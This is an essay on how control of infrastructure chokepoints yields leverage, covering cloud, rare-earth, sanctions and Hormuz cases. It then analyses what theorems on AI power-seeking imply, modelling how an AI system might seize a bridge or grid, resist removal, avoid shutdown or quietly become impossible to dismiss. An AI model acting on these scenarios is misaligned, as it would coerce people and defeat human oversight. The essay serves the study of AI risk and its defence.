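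Backup systems can sometimes spread a failure. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) describes how Workday, whose software more than 10,000 companies use, failed on the same day as the ground stop because of an unintended connection between its live databases and its disaster recovery system. During the Microsoft outage, the service automatically moved traffic away from servers that had failed. This helps only while the remaining servers have spare capacity. If half the servers stop, each of the rest has to do twice the work, and at the worst point of the outage more than 80 percent of the servers were not responding.

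The same arithmetic applies to competing companies. If two cloud providers each serve half the market and run at 70 percent of capacity, either one would have to run at 140 percent to serve everybody. Only the first customers to switch would find room, so a backup that works for any one customer may not work for all of them at once. A threat to cut off a single customer is weaker in this respect than a threat to cut off everyone, because that customer can move to the other provider without competing for space.

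Using independent providers helps. In May 2024 a configuration mistake at Google Cloud deleted the account of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. UniSuper had kept copies in two regions, but both were in the same account and were deleted with it. It recovered over the next two weeks with the help of backups at another provider. Form3, a payments company on the Treasury's list, goes further and runs its services on several clouds at once.

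All these failures were accidents whose shared causes struck at random, but an AI system that wanted leverage would choose when to cause a failure. If it ran both of a bank's clouds, or if copies of one model ran them, the tenth in the calculation would no longer apply, because the system or the copies could refuse service from the main supplier and the backup together whenever they chose.

### How firm the ranking is

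The judgements about the harm from losing electricity and about slowness in chips are the most secure, because both follow from physical facts. The evidence on blackouts also comes from official investigations and mortality statistics. Only a big change, such as cheap home batteries that lasted a week, would lower electricity's rating.

The high scores for cloud services and card networks in the last column are less certain. They apply to countries that depend on foreign companies. Most of these companies have their headquarters in the United States, where the government can order the owner to act and can usually reach the people who hold the credentials. An American city threatened by an AI system inside an American cloud would have a better chance of override than a British one, so both rows would fall to medium for the United States. Nobody has tested how quickly a cloud company could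 remove an AI system that was running its network and resisted removal. If removal took a few days, a medium score would be justified everywhere, but if it took several months, the cloud would be the most dangerous entry in the table.

Cloud services and the other sectors also depend on one another. Haranas reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the customers affected when Microsoft's email failed. A bank's card payments may run on a cloud, which needs electricity, and the power company's planners may use the same cloud. Scoring each sector separately probably underrates the sectors that the others rely on, chiefly electricity and cloud computing.

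The ranking of AI services is the least certain. Market shares and a few outages are weak evidence of how much work people could still do without them, and no official body appears to measure that. A company could find out by switching its models off for a day and recording what stopped. AI services would belong below mobile networks if most work continued, and much higher if staff could no longer do the work at all, however many suppliers the company had.

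## How long leverage lasts once it is used

Once the holder of a chokepoint cuts off access, the target has to find a substitute, or get the facility back, before its supplies run out. Suppose the island town eats 100 sacks of flour a week, rowing boats can bring 30, and the bakery has 350 in store. With the bridge raised, the store shrinks by 70 sacks a week and lasts five weeks, but a ferry takes ten. In general, a target that needs N a week, can still get A from elsewhere and has S in store can hold out for

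$$\frac{S}{N-A}\ \text{weeks}$$

If the townspeople cut back by about a third, to 65 sacks a week, the store shrinks by only 35 sacks a week. It then lasts twice as long, which is enough time for the ferry to arrive.

### Masks and magnets

When China curbed mask exports in early 2020, American producers could meet less than a tenth of domestic demand, and health officials discouraged the public from wearing masks so that doctors and nurses would have enough. By the summer there were enough masks for states and cities to require them. China wanted the masks for its own people and made no demand of Washington. If it had made one, it would have needed an answer within a few months. American N95 output quadrupled within a year, which Fishman uses to show that masks were no chokepoint. But the increase did not end the dependence permanently, because many of the new mask makers closed once cheap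 imports returned.

China made demands over rare earths, the metals in the magnets that electric motors and missiles need. In April 2025 it responded to President Trump's tariffs by restricting exports. Within weeks, Ford had temporarily closed its Explorer factory, and the arms maker Raytheon was looking for another source of a mineral it needs for Tomahawk missiles. Washington agreed to scale back the tariffs if China suspended the restrictions.

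On 29 September the United States extended its chip export controls to companies' foreign affiliates, and ten days later China announced wider rare-earth controls. At a meeting in Busan, South Korea, both sides agreed to suspend their measures for a year. The United States also began to ease restrictions on selling Nvidia's advanced chips to China.

Fishman attributes China's success to the difference in what each country stood to lose. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. Researchers at the US Geological Survey estimated that losing 30 percent of the supply of neodymium, a rare earth, would cut American output by 2.2 percent, or more than $600 billion, which is over 170 times China's export earnings.

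The ratio somewhat overstates China's position, because an embargo costs China more than lost sales. Camba (2026) points out in *The Burn and the Choke* that China's own magnet and motor makers buy the same materials. After a shipment disruption in August 2025, the Chinese benchmark price of one key oxide rose about 40 percent. China also gained far less than $600 billion. Apart from the easing of restrictions on Nvidia's chips, it mostly persuaded Washington to reverse measures from that same year.

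Even so, China could hold out longer than its customers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought the United States could break China's hold in two years, and a typical new mine takes nine, but Ford's factory had lasted only weeks. How long each company could last depended heavily on its stocks. Camba reports that Hyundai and Kia held about a year's supply of rare earths and magnets, and that the American defence stockpile could sustain selected production for several months. A chokepoint holder that can choose its targets will have the most leverage over those with the smallest stocks.

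### Eight years' notice

Russia had more time to prepare than Ford did. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States shut some Russian firms out of parts of its financial system. Russia spent the next eight years building the payment links that blunted the sanctions of 2022.

Russia had prepared by moving much of its central bank's reserves out of dollars, but it had put a good part of them into euros. This left it exposed if the United States and the European Union acted together. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union joined the United States in freezing the reserves, and Russia lost the use of roughly $300 billion.

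Western governments gained less than they had hoped. The Biden administration had warned of "swift and severe consequences" to deter an invasion, but Russia invaded anyway. The sanctions made Russia's foreign trade slower and more expensive but did not make Russia withdraw.

China also took the 2014 sanctions as a warning. It launched its own cross-border payment system in 2015, and Fishman counts about 1,700 participating institutions in more than 120 countries now. The system does not rival the dollar in normal times, but Fishman describes it as insurance that China could expand quickly if the United States cut the country off.

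The dollar's share of international payments rose in the three years after the freeze. That doesn't show that American financial leverage was undiminished, because a target's ability to do without the dollar depends on how much a spare payment system could carry in an emergency, not on how much it carries today. If the first small alternative removes the most leverage, as Clayton and colleagues argue, American power could shrink considerably before the change was visible in the dollar's share of payments.

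### Nine months at the Strait of Hormuz

The Strait of Hormuz is the best recent test, because Iran has used its leverage there continuously since the war began on 28 February 2026. A few cheap strikes were enough to frighten other countries' shippers, although analysts had assumed that closing the strait would take scores of mines and would stop Iran's own oil exports too.

Before the war, more than 20 million barrels of oil and oil products passed through the Strait of Hormuz each day. Axios' *Iran war projected to bring first oil demand drop since COVID* (2026) puts the figure for early April at 3.8 million. Saudi Arabia sent more oil through its pipeline to the Red Sea, but the region's exports were still down by over 13 million barrels a day. In March, oil-importing countries had agreed to release 400 million barrels from their emergency stocks, enough to replace the lost exports for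 about a month.

Iran made its largest gains in those first weeks. American war aims shifted, and Washington also eased sanctions on Russian oil and lifted them on about 140 million barrels of Iranian oil, simply to bring prices down. Fishman says the United States was in effect funding its enemy during a war.

Then the targets adapted, partly by copying Iran. *Exclusive-The U.S. is using an Iranian smuggling tactic to sneak oil out* (Dalatey, Saul and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American military used drones and helicopters to guide convoys out of the Gulf so that they could transfer their oil to waiting tankers. According to Gulf Times' *IEA sees significant 2027 oil surplus after Hormuz recovery*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) credited such transfers with helping to raise Middle East oil flows from 9.6 million barrels a day in May to about 12 million in early June.

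Iran meanwhile tried to impose a permanent toll, announcing in March that ships would have to pay for safe passage. Iran said swindlers soon began taking cryptocurrency for fake permits, and in May it set up an authority to issue real ones. An AI system that made demands over a network would have a similar problem, since anyone could pretend to be it and a target that paid the wrong party would get nothing.

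Enforcing the toll was harder still. In August Iran blacklisted 45 tankers for breaking its rules. MarineLink's *Strait of Hormuz Commodity Vessel Transits at Three-Month Low* (2026) quotes an analyst who was unsure how Iran could make the tankers comply. The strait was then carrying 6–7 million barrels a day.

The United States also used Iran's dependence on the strait against it by blockading Iranian ports from 13 April until the two governments reached a deal in June, and again from 14 July, after fighting resumed. In October neither side was giving way. Hislop (2026), in *Iran Hormuz Talks Stall as Oil Tops $116*, reports that Iran wanted the blockade lifted, while the United States wanted the strait reopened and Iran to make concessions on its nuclear programme.

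North Sea crude reached $136 a barrel that month, so Iran could still hurt others. By mid-November the price was around $93. *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the Gulf's oil exports in October were 26 percent below their pre-war level, although ship traffic through the strait in November was still about 65 percent below. Diesel in Europe cost 77 percent more than before the war.

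EconoTimes cites an estimate that 10–12 million barrels of oil a day were still getting through the Strait of Hormuz in early December, about half the pre-war flow. The 6 percent in its *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) covers only ships that broadcast their position, and many now cross without doing so. That article also cites a count of 33 strikes on commercial shipping in November. Ship & Bunker's *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (2026) puts Brent crude at about $96 on 2 December and quotes bank analysts who expected a growing surplus of oil in 2027.

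The day before, Trump had said that Washington no longer saw a need for an agreement with Tehran, according to EconoTimes' *Brent Settles at $94.79 as Hormuz Shipping Risks Lift Oil Prices* (2026). That may have been bluster, and the strait was still dangerous. But Iran could hit tankers every week and still not get the blockade lifted, so its power to disrupt shipping had outlasted its power to obtain concessions.

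An AI system that uses a chokepoint may also lose much of its leverage as others develop alternatives. Xinhua's *Hormuz crisis reshapes global energy outlook, accelerates electrification* (2026) reports that Gulf producers are pursuing pipelines that could carry around 7 million barrels a day past the Strait of Hormuz. Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026) describes an IEA scenario in which serious risks to shipping persist and the need for oil to pass through the strait falls from 20 million barrels a day to 8.5 million in 2030 and under 2 million by 2035. This is a scenario, not a forecast, but it suggests that replacing nearly all of the oil shipped through the strait would take about a decade, and replacing the first half would take much less time.

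### Wearing it out

Fishman argues that each use of a chokepoint makes later uses less effective, and Camba finds this pattern in China's use of rare earths. After China cut rare-earth supplies to Japan in 2010, prices rose tenfold by some estimates, and Japan found other suppliers. Russia once provided about 40 percent of the European Union's gas imports, but Europe replaced most of its Russian energy within two years of the invasion of Ukraine.

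However, using leverage does not always erode it, and lost leverage can grow back if the holder behaves well for long enough. Fifteen years after Japan's scare, China still refined roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths, because its supplies were cheap and reliable again and few people wanted to pay for a mine they might not need. The same thing happened with the mask makers.

Camba thinks American chip controls will stay effective longer than China's rare-earth controls, because each new generation of chips renews China's dependence. That may be true over ten years. But in 2025, Washington relaxed its chip controls to keep rare-earth magnets coming, so the less durable form of leverage prevailed in the short term. Chip controls also weaken over time. Clayton and colleagues used language models to analyse companies' earnings calls and found that Chinese firms had responded to the controls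 by spending more on their own research.

This counts against the idea that an AI system could take over by making a series of small demands. Fishman advises governments against tightening sanctions step by step, because the target starts adapting after the first step and the pressure levels off. Similarly, the first time the bridge owner asked for a seat on the council, someone would find out what a ferry would cost. Small demands work only if each concession delays the ferry by more than the demand hastened it. Closing the boatyard might do that, but it is also the demand most likely to make the town realize what the owner is planning.

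A single irreversible demand avoids the problem. Iran and China both got their quickest concessions before anybody had adapted.

### Sending in the constables

The United States could not send police to reopen China's refineries. At Hormuz it bombed Iranian positions along the coast and escorted ships, but nine months later traffic was still far below normal. A government dealing with an AI-run facility on its own soil would start from a much better position because it could send police. The AI's leverage would then last only until a substitute was available or the police got the facility working again.

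The government would often need no special powers. If an AI system stopped obeying the company that owned the bridge, the company would want to regain control and would invite the police in. Emergency powers matter when the owner refuses to help, perhaps because it doesn't believe the system is dangerous or because the system makes it a lot of money.

Governments have taken over infrastructure against its owners' wishes. President Wilson took control of America's railways in December 1917 under a 1916 law, and the government ran them for 26 months. Congress guaranteed the owners an income based on their earnings before the takeover. The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president take over radio stations in a national emergency, but wired networks only during a war or the threat of one, and an AI system's control of a telephone network might not count as either. British ministers can requisition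 property by emergency regulation, but the regulations lapse within days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days unless ministers make new ones.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, although no law authorized the seizure. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no authority to do so. Congress had considered giving presidents such a power in 1947 and decided against it. In an opinion that later courts have relied on heavily, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress.

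The ruling came on 2 June, after the government had held the mills for nearly eight weeks. In an emergency that lasted days, a similar ruling would come too late to stop the override. The prospect of one could still slow the override, because officials who expect to lose in court may hesitate, and the owner may refuse to hand over passwords without a valid order. Legislators can also act quickly. In April 2025 the British Parliament met on a Saturday and passed a law that day letting ministers direct the steelworks at Scunthorpe, whose Chinese owner was preparing to close the blast furnaces.

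A government's powers end at its border. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. This did not secure the factory in China that most of Nexperia's chips passed through, and Beijing blocked exports from there. European carmakers began to run short of chips, and in November the Dutch suspended their order.

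In practice, a government's ability to take over infrastructure is limited by whether it has the staff to run it. Truman's order seizing the steel mills left the companies' presidents in charge, and the steelworkers kept working. The Scunthorpe steelworks also kept its workforce. Staffing was harder in 1981, when President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers. Supervisors, non-striking controllers and military controllers soon had most flights running, but staffing took years to recover.

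Reagan could break the 1981 air traffic controllers' strike because several thousand other people still knew how to direct aircraft. If an AI system had been doing that work for ten years, there might be no such people left. The government could enter the control building within an hour, but it could then spend months training people unless it trusted another AI system to take over. The Pentagon could use other AI systems when it replaced Claude, but Claude was not resisting the change.

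### Speed, several places at once, and a plug

An AI system could act much faster than Iran or China did. It could change its terms for every customer within minutes, and if it ran a payment network, it would detect a company opening an account elsewhere the same day.

Speed is less useful for coercion than for disruption, because a target has to understand the demand and believe the threat before complying. A cabinet can't change a law in ten minutes. A very short deadline might still work on one frightened manager who controls a single switch. Defenders could also use AI, which would help them move software to another cloud but do little to speed up work on a pipeline.

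The ability to act in several places at once seems more dangerous because it can lengthen replacement time. The ferry takes ten weeks if the shipyard has electricity. If the same system also controls the power station, and the town needs three weeks to restore the supply, the ferry arrives after thirteen weeks, but the flour runs out after ten, even on short rations. The same few engineers may also have to retake both sites. But the baker and the power station's customers would now have a common enemy, and a town that might have paid off a bridge owner could decide this was an attack.

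Unlike the Iranian government, an AI system would also depend on things its target could disconnect. Data centres commonly keep enough generator fuel for a day or two. A system that blacked out its own region would need to win its concession before the fuel ran out or find people willing to deliver more diesel. Chip suppliers could also put pressure on it, but much more slowly.

Copies in other regions would survive a local blackout, but they could control the town's bridge only through a network connection. Cutting that connection at the bridge might be the quickest override, and no one would have to find the copies or agree to switch off AI in general. This would end the threat to raise the bridge, but the town could then operate it only if it had kept a bridge-keeper.

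Mutual dependence is a weak protection when one side can cut off the other without cutting off itself. Iran needed the strait too, which people had expected to restrain it before the war, but it found a way to stop other countries' oil while its own kept moving. An AI system running a power grid would likewise try to spare the lines that fed its own machines. The United States responded to Iran selectively as well, by blockading only Iranian ports. A government could do the same to an AI system by cutting power only to the data centre it ran on, if the government knew which one that was.

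## What chokepoints add to formal arguments that AI would seek power

An AI system that could control a chokepoint would still need a reason to do so. People who expect AI systems to seek power usually argue that almost any goal would give a system a reason to seek it, and several of them have proved theorems in support. The theorems describe simplified agents in worlds without payment networks, power grids or police. Facts about infrastructure can supply some of what the theorems leave out, but not all of it.

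### Means that suit many ends

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all self-improving AI systems would protect themselves from harm, guard their goals against changes and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and expected them unless designers explicitly counteracted them. For example, the system that runs the town's bridge can't work towards its goals if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it places no value on its own survival.

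*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the general claim its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The paper also presented the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. For example, a very capable system might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. If both theses are right, people can predict some of what a system will do to achieve its final goals without knowing what those goals are.

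Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading. Most people file their tax returns because not filing would interfere with their other plans, not because they feel an urge to file. An AI system would probably seek control of a chokepoint for the same kind of reason, and keep it only while it was useful for its other goals.

Bostrom also described cases in which an agent would change its own goals. For example, if others won't deal with an agent they can't trust, the agent could adopt keeping its word as a final goal and let them check that it had done so. An AI system that managed this would escape the assurance dilemma, because the town could believe its promise to lower the bridge. But the town would need a reliable way to read the system's goals, and even current systems are hard to interpret.

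### The region next door

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) expresses the point about resources mathematically. Its model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent chooses an action for every region, and its resources determine which actions are available. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and follows the available plan with the highest total value.

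Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if a plan for taking resources from that region yields at least as many resources as it uses, and those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal strategy takes something from the region. The same holds when the agent cares about the region, if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

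A resource in this model can be anything that makes further actions possible, including a technology, so control of a bridge would qualify. Suppose an AI system cares mainly about the town's workshops, and can bring them to a value of 10 without the bridge and 14 with it. If the state of the bridge itself makes a difference of at most 3 to the system, the gain of 4 is larger and the system takes the bridge. If that difference can be as large as 5, the theorem doesn't determine what the system will do.

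Their own example is a universe made of ones and zeros, with an agent that wants ones. The agent can burn a digit for a unit of energy, which scrambles that digit permanently, or spend a unit to change a zero into a one. In a region it doesn't care about, it burns every digit or all but one, provided there are enough zeros to change elsewhere. In a region it does care about, it changes the zeros or burns them, so it leaves neither kind of region alone.

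Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer people who expect AI systems to trade with humans or ignore them. Although there is more energy in space than on Earth, the agent takes both if both give it a net gain. It trades only while trading brings in more than taking would. They accept that trade may well be the better choice for a machine not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model leaves out most of what limits the leverage a chokepoint gives. Nothing in the model happens by chance, and the agent always finds the best plan. Other agents appear only as predictable features of a region. The agent itself is not part of the world it acts on, so nobody can destroy it unless the modeller adds a special rule. Their theorem shows why an agent would take an undefended bridge, but it doesn't cover a plan that might end with constables occupying the bridge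 house, because such a plan doesn't reliably gain more resources than it uses.

### Shuffling the rewards

The best-known theorem comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems by rewarding them for what they do. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study an agent that moves between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of behaving that collects as much reward as possible. They define the power an agent has in state $s$ as

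$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

- $R(s)$ is the reward for being in state $s$. The formula subtracts it because the agent is already there.
- $V^*_R(s)$ is the most reward the agent can collect from $s$ onwards.
- $\gamma$ is a number between zero and one that says how much a reward keeps of its value for each step the agent has to wait.
- $\mathbb{E}_R$ is an average over all the reward functions the agent might have.
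- The fraction in front turns a total into an average per step.

Power in this sense is how well an agent could do on average across many different goals. Suppose every state has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, and one that can choose the best of three has 3/4.

Turner and colleagues define what "most" reward functions favour by taking any reward function and shuffling its numbers among the states. Suppose an agent can end up shut down, at the bridge or at the harbour, and the rewards are 5, 2 and 1. There are six ways to assign those rewards, and shutdown gets the 5 in only two. In the other four, the agent does better by staying on. The theorem generalises this to any case where the places an agent could end up after one action include a relabelled copy of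 those it could reach by another. At least as many shuffles then favour the first action as favour the second.

Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, so most shuffles favour avoiding it. In Turner and colleagues' example of the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to one final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's real score. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, strengthens this result. In a small test environment, at least three-quarters of the shuffles favour avoiding shutdown, and the share can grow with the number of alternatives. For Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million favours dying at once.

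These results assume that the agent sees its whole situation and behaves optimally. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that counting shuffles treats them all as equally likely, although designers try to choose good reward functions. They also say that they have not proved that superintelligent systems would seek power, and that they don't yet know when an agent seeking power would disempower others.

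Turner and colleagues also show that the route to more power can be the slower route to most goals. Suppose a robot is equally likely to want to end up at the harbour, the market or the mine. A long road through a control point leads to all three, and a shorter road leads only to the harbour and the market. The control point gives the robot more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but going there is worthwhile only if the robot wants the mine, which is a third of the time. These figures match an environment that Turner and colleagues construct. An AI system that wants punctual deliveries may likewise have no use for control over the town.

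A chokepoint gives its holder leverage because other people have to pass through it, and Turner and colleagues' model includes no other people. Researchers in this field also write about "bottleneck states", but they mean something like a doorway, which is useful to an agent because the agent itself has to pass through it to reach many places.

### One outcome against three

A small calculation shows how the theorem might apply to the bridge. Suppose the AI system that operates it can either keep obeying the town, which leads to one outcome, or take control, which makes three others possible. Nobody knows the system's goals, so we can give each of the four outcomes a random utility between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely and each utility independent of the others. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that exact shares can be calculated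 under this assumption, but leaves the calculations to others.

The system is equally likely to prefer any of the four outcomes. Three of them require control of the bridge, so three-quarters of such systems take control of it.

That assumes the attempt can't fail. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability $q$ and that failure is worth zero, the worst possible result. Let $M$ be the best of the three new outcomes and $u$ the value of obeying. The system tries only if $qM$ is greater than $u$. Because $u$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below $qM$ is simply $qM$. The best of three random values averages 3/4, so the share of systems that try is

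$$\frac{3q}{4}$$

The share falls below half when $q$ is less than two-thirds.

If control opens $n$ outcomes and $q$ is the chance of holding it, the share of systems that would seek control is $qn/(n+1)$, which stays below $q$ however many outcomes are added. If a control point opened a million outcomes but could be held only half the time, just under half of all systems would seek it. The same kind of counting gives such an extreme result for Pac-Man because Pac-Man can avoid dying without risking anything.

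Failure may also be worth more than zero, because a system that fails might keep some of what it would have had by obeying. This would change the share a great deal.

| Chance of success | Failure loses everything | Failure loses half | Failure loses nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 68% | 71% | 75% |
| 67% | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| 50% | 38% | 50% | 75% |
| 20% | 15% | 25% | 75% |

If failure leaves a system no worse off, three-quarters of systems try to gain power, however low the chance of success. A loss that the system suffers even when it succeeds lowers that share. When success is certain, a loss equal to a quarter of the difference in value between the worst and best possible outcomes lowers it to about half.

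Chokepoints therefore matter to the argument when they raise the chance of success or reduce what the system stands to lose by trying. An operator that already runs the bridge has a better chance than an intruder. But success means winning the concession, and Iran's failure to get the blockade lifted shows that disruption alone may not achieve that. Override also lowers $q$. The last column of the table is the worrying one. A system that expects its owner to replace it next week may be close to that case, because it has little left to lose.

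### Kinds of power that can't be ranked

Tarsney also proves results that need far weaker assumptions. These assume that an agent maximises expected utility, which is the value of each outcome weighted by its probability, and that there is no reason to think it favours one outcome over another. The agent's power is the range of outcome probabilities it can bring about. If one option lets such an agent do everything another would and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the option widens what the agent can do in every direction, as extra money might, the agent will almost certainly choose it and will accept a small enough risk to get it.

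Free information therefore never hurts such an agent, because it can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway. This applies to the panopticon effect, since a system that runs a payment network loses nothing by looking at who pays whom. Tarsney's results therefore give much more support to the prediction that an AI system would watch than to the prediction that it would make threats, since a threat puts its position at risk.

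The same reasoning applies to gaining control quietly. A bridge operator that secretly became impossible to dismiss could still obey every order, and could also refuse one. It would lose no options unless someone found out. If it made a demand, it would lose the option of being a trusted operator.

Most real choices give up some abilities to gain others. For such choices, Tarsney shows that no measure of power can both rank every pair of options and predict which one a random agent will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it give any one outcome a probability of one half and each of the others one sixth. An agent that likes every outcome but one prefers the first option, which guarantees it a good result, while the second gives it a five-in-six chance. An agent that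 likes only one outcome prefers the second option, which gives it a one-in-two chance instead of one in three.

Control of a chokepoint mainly gives an AI system the power to stop things. That power should appeal directly to a system that is content with most futures but wants to prevent one, such as its own replacement. A system that is content with only a few futures would have to bargain with that power to get what it wants done.

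The calculation about the bridge also depends on what we assume satisfies a system. Suppose each outcome either satisfies the system completely or is worth nothing to it, and failure is again worth nothing. If nine outcomes in ten satisfy it, only about 10 percent of systems would try to take control, whatever the odds of success, short of certainty. If one outcome in ten satisfies it, about 71 percent of systems with any preference would try.

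Tarsney thinks an agent's behavior is much easier to predict when it could get absolute power (the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty) or something close to it. Almost every agent would find that attractive unless it already expected to do very well or had to give up a great deal to try for it. In a world like today's, where even the most powerful people have nothing like absolute power and seeking more power is risky, the thesis may predict little.

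On present evidence, no chokepoint offers close to absolute power. In the earlier example, even near-complete control of a country's foreign finance threatened only about 7 percent of national income. Control of the whole electricity grid would give more leverage for a few days. The closest case would be every AI model on the market stopping work together, and even then the models could obtain only what people were able to give.

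A chokepoint could still be a step towards something larger if the town could never take back its first concession. An agent would then have to discount the value of the final prize by the chance that every step succeeds. Three steps with a 70 percent chance each would all succeed only 34 percent of the time. If failure at any step lost everything, fewer than 34 percent of the random systems in the calculation would make the attempt.

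But a system doesn't need near-absolute power to gain from a chokepoint. If its only goal is to avoid being switched off, control of one hospital's electricity might be enough. Tarsney argues only that people who don't know a system's goals can't predict such an attempt from the opportunity alone.

Tarsney leaves open when seeking power means taking it from others. In one example, several friends are ordering a pizza and each will happily accept whatever anyone else suggests, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Leverage over a chokepoint never works this way, because it consists of making people concede something they would rather keep. This adds to the theorems by showing that where an AI system's best route to its goal runs through other people's dependence on it, the system gains power by disempowering people.

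### Helpful, pursued, pursued to the end

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems, even if correct, support much weaker conclusions than people have drawn from them. Thorstad mainly criticizes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument that, because it is difficult to give AI systems the right goals, they could seek power and permanently disempower humanity.

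Power may well help with many goals, but even if it helps with most, it doesn't follow that most agents will pursue it. An agent with several goals won't sacrifice the rest to gain something useful for some of them. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. People who pursue money or influence nearly always stop far short of trying to rule the world. Carlsmith's conclusion depends on agents pursuing power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds no good argument that many would.

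Most of what an AI system can obtain by controlling a chokepoint falls between these extremes. A system that demanded a seat on the council would be pursuing power, but not on a catastrophic scale. Evidence that chokepoints yield moderate concessions therefore supports the prediction that some systems would seek moderate power, but does little to close the gap Thorstad identifies.

Thorstad makes three objections to Turner and colleagues. The simplest is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as taking over. The second uses a thought experiment called Dreamland, in which designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. By the theorem's own method of counting, most reward functions now favour going to Dreamland. If Turner and colleagues accept this, designers have an easy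 fix for the danger. They could instead reply that a clever agent would see that one way of counting sheep is much like another, but then the number of states would be little guide to whether an agent would avoid shutdown either.

The bridge calculation has the same weakness because it treated obeying as one outcome. It could just as well have listed a hundred ways of obeying, each with its own random utility, and the share of systems that take control would have fallen from 75 percent to 3 percent without any change to the bridge. Tarsney's results about having strictly more options avoid this objection because they compare abilities instead of counting outcomes. They apply to an operator that gains the ability to refuse orders without losing any other ability.

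Thorstad's last objection is that a count of shuffles doesn't show how likely training is to produce a system that wants to avoid shutdown. A decent person might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a criminal, and adding blackmail and murder to the list produces many more shuffles that favour crime. But this doesn't show that the decent person nearly became a criminal.

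That seems right, and it moves the dispute to how well training works. Thorstad accepts that training goes wrong. One agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But Thorstad thinks such failures are typical of simple systems, and reports that GPT-4o, by then an old model, refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. A chatbot's answer to an imaginary question is weak evidence of how a system would behave in a control room. And the AI agents that entered outside organisations' computer systems during tests in 2026 were not simple systems. Tarsney, who is also unsure how hard the problem will be, adds that even a 50 percent chance of a superintelligent system seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry.

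Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also starts from an agent with random desires. Such an agent leans towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires, and by Thorstad's account it may also favour keeping options open. But Gallow does not think it would lean towards power. Carlsmith once wrote that power is useful "almost by definition", and Gallow objects to relying on the definition. If power means being able to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, then it is useful, but we can't infer from this what an agent will do when it has to give something up to gain power.

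Using a chokepoint as leverage always puts something at risk, such as the holder's tolls, electricity or position, so the claim that the leverage is useful could be false. Gallow's findings also count against some uses of it, such as threats, which leave a lot to chance because the outcome depends on whether frightened people give way. Thorstad reports Gallow's further argument that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. For example, an AI system that ruined a town could no longer bargain with the people there.

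### When an attempt would be worth it

Carlsmith has since set out in more detail when trying to take over would be rational for an AI system. The system must be able to make plans, act on them and follow them through, and the plans it considers must include taking over. It must also care about what happens in the world, and over a long enough period for a takeover to pay off, so a system that only wanted coffee in the next five minutes would have no reason to try.

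Chokepoints shorten the time before gaining power becomes useful. Raising an army or building an industry takes years, but a blackout does serious harm within hours, and a frightened government might make concessions within days. A system whose goals extend only to the end of the month could therefore benefit from controlling a power grid, even though raising an army would take too long to help it.

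Even a system that meets these conditions has to compare its best plan for taking over with its best peaceful alternative. Carlsmith lists what enters the comparison, and a simple inequality can express it, although Carlsmith cautions that the parts may not combine so neatly. The attempt is worthwhile if

$$qS + (1-q)F - I > B$$

- $q$ is the chance of success.
- $S$ is how much the system values what it would have after succeeding.
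- $F$ is how much it values what it would have after failing.
- $I$ is how strongly it objects to what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or hurting people.
- $B$ is the value of the best peaceful alternative.

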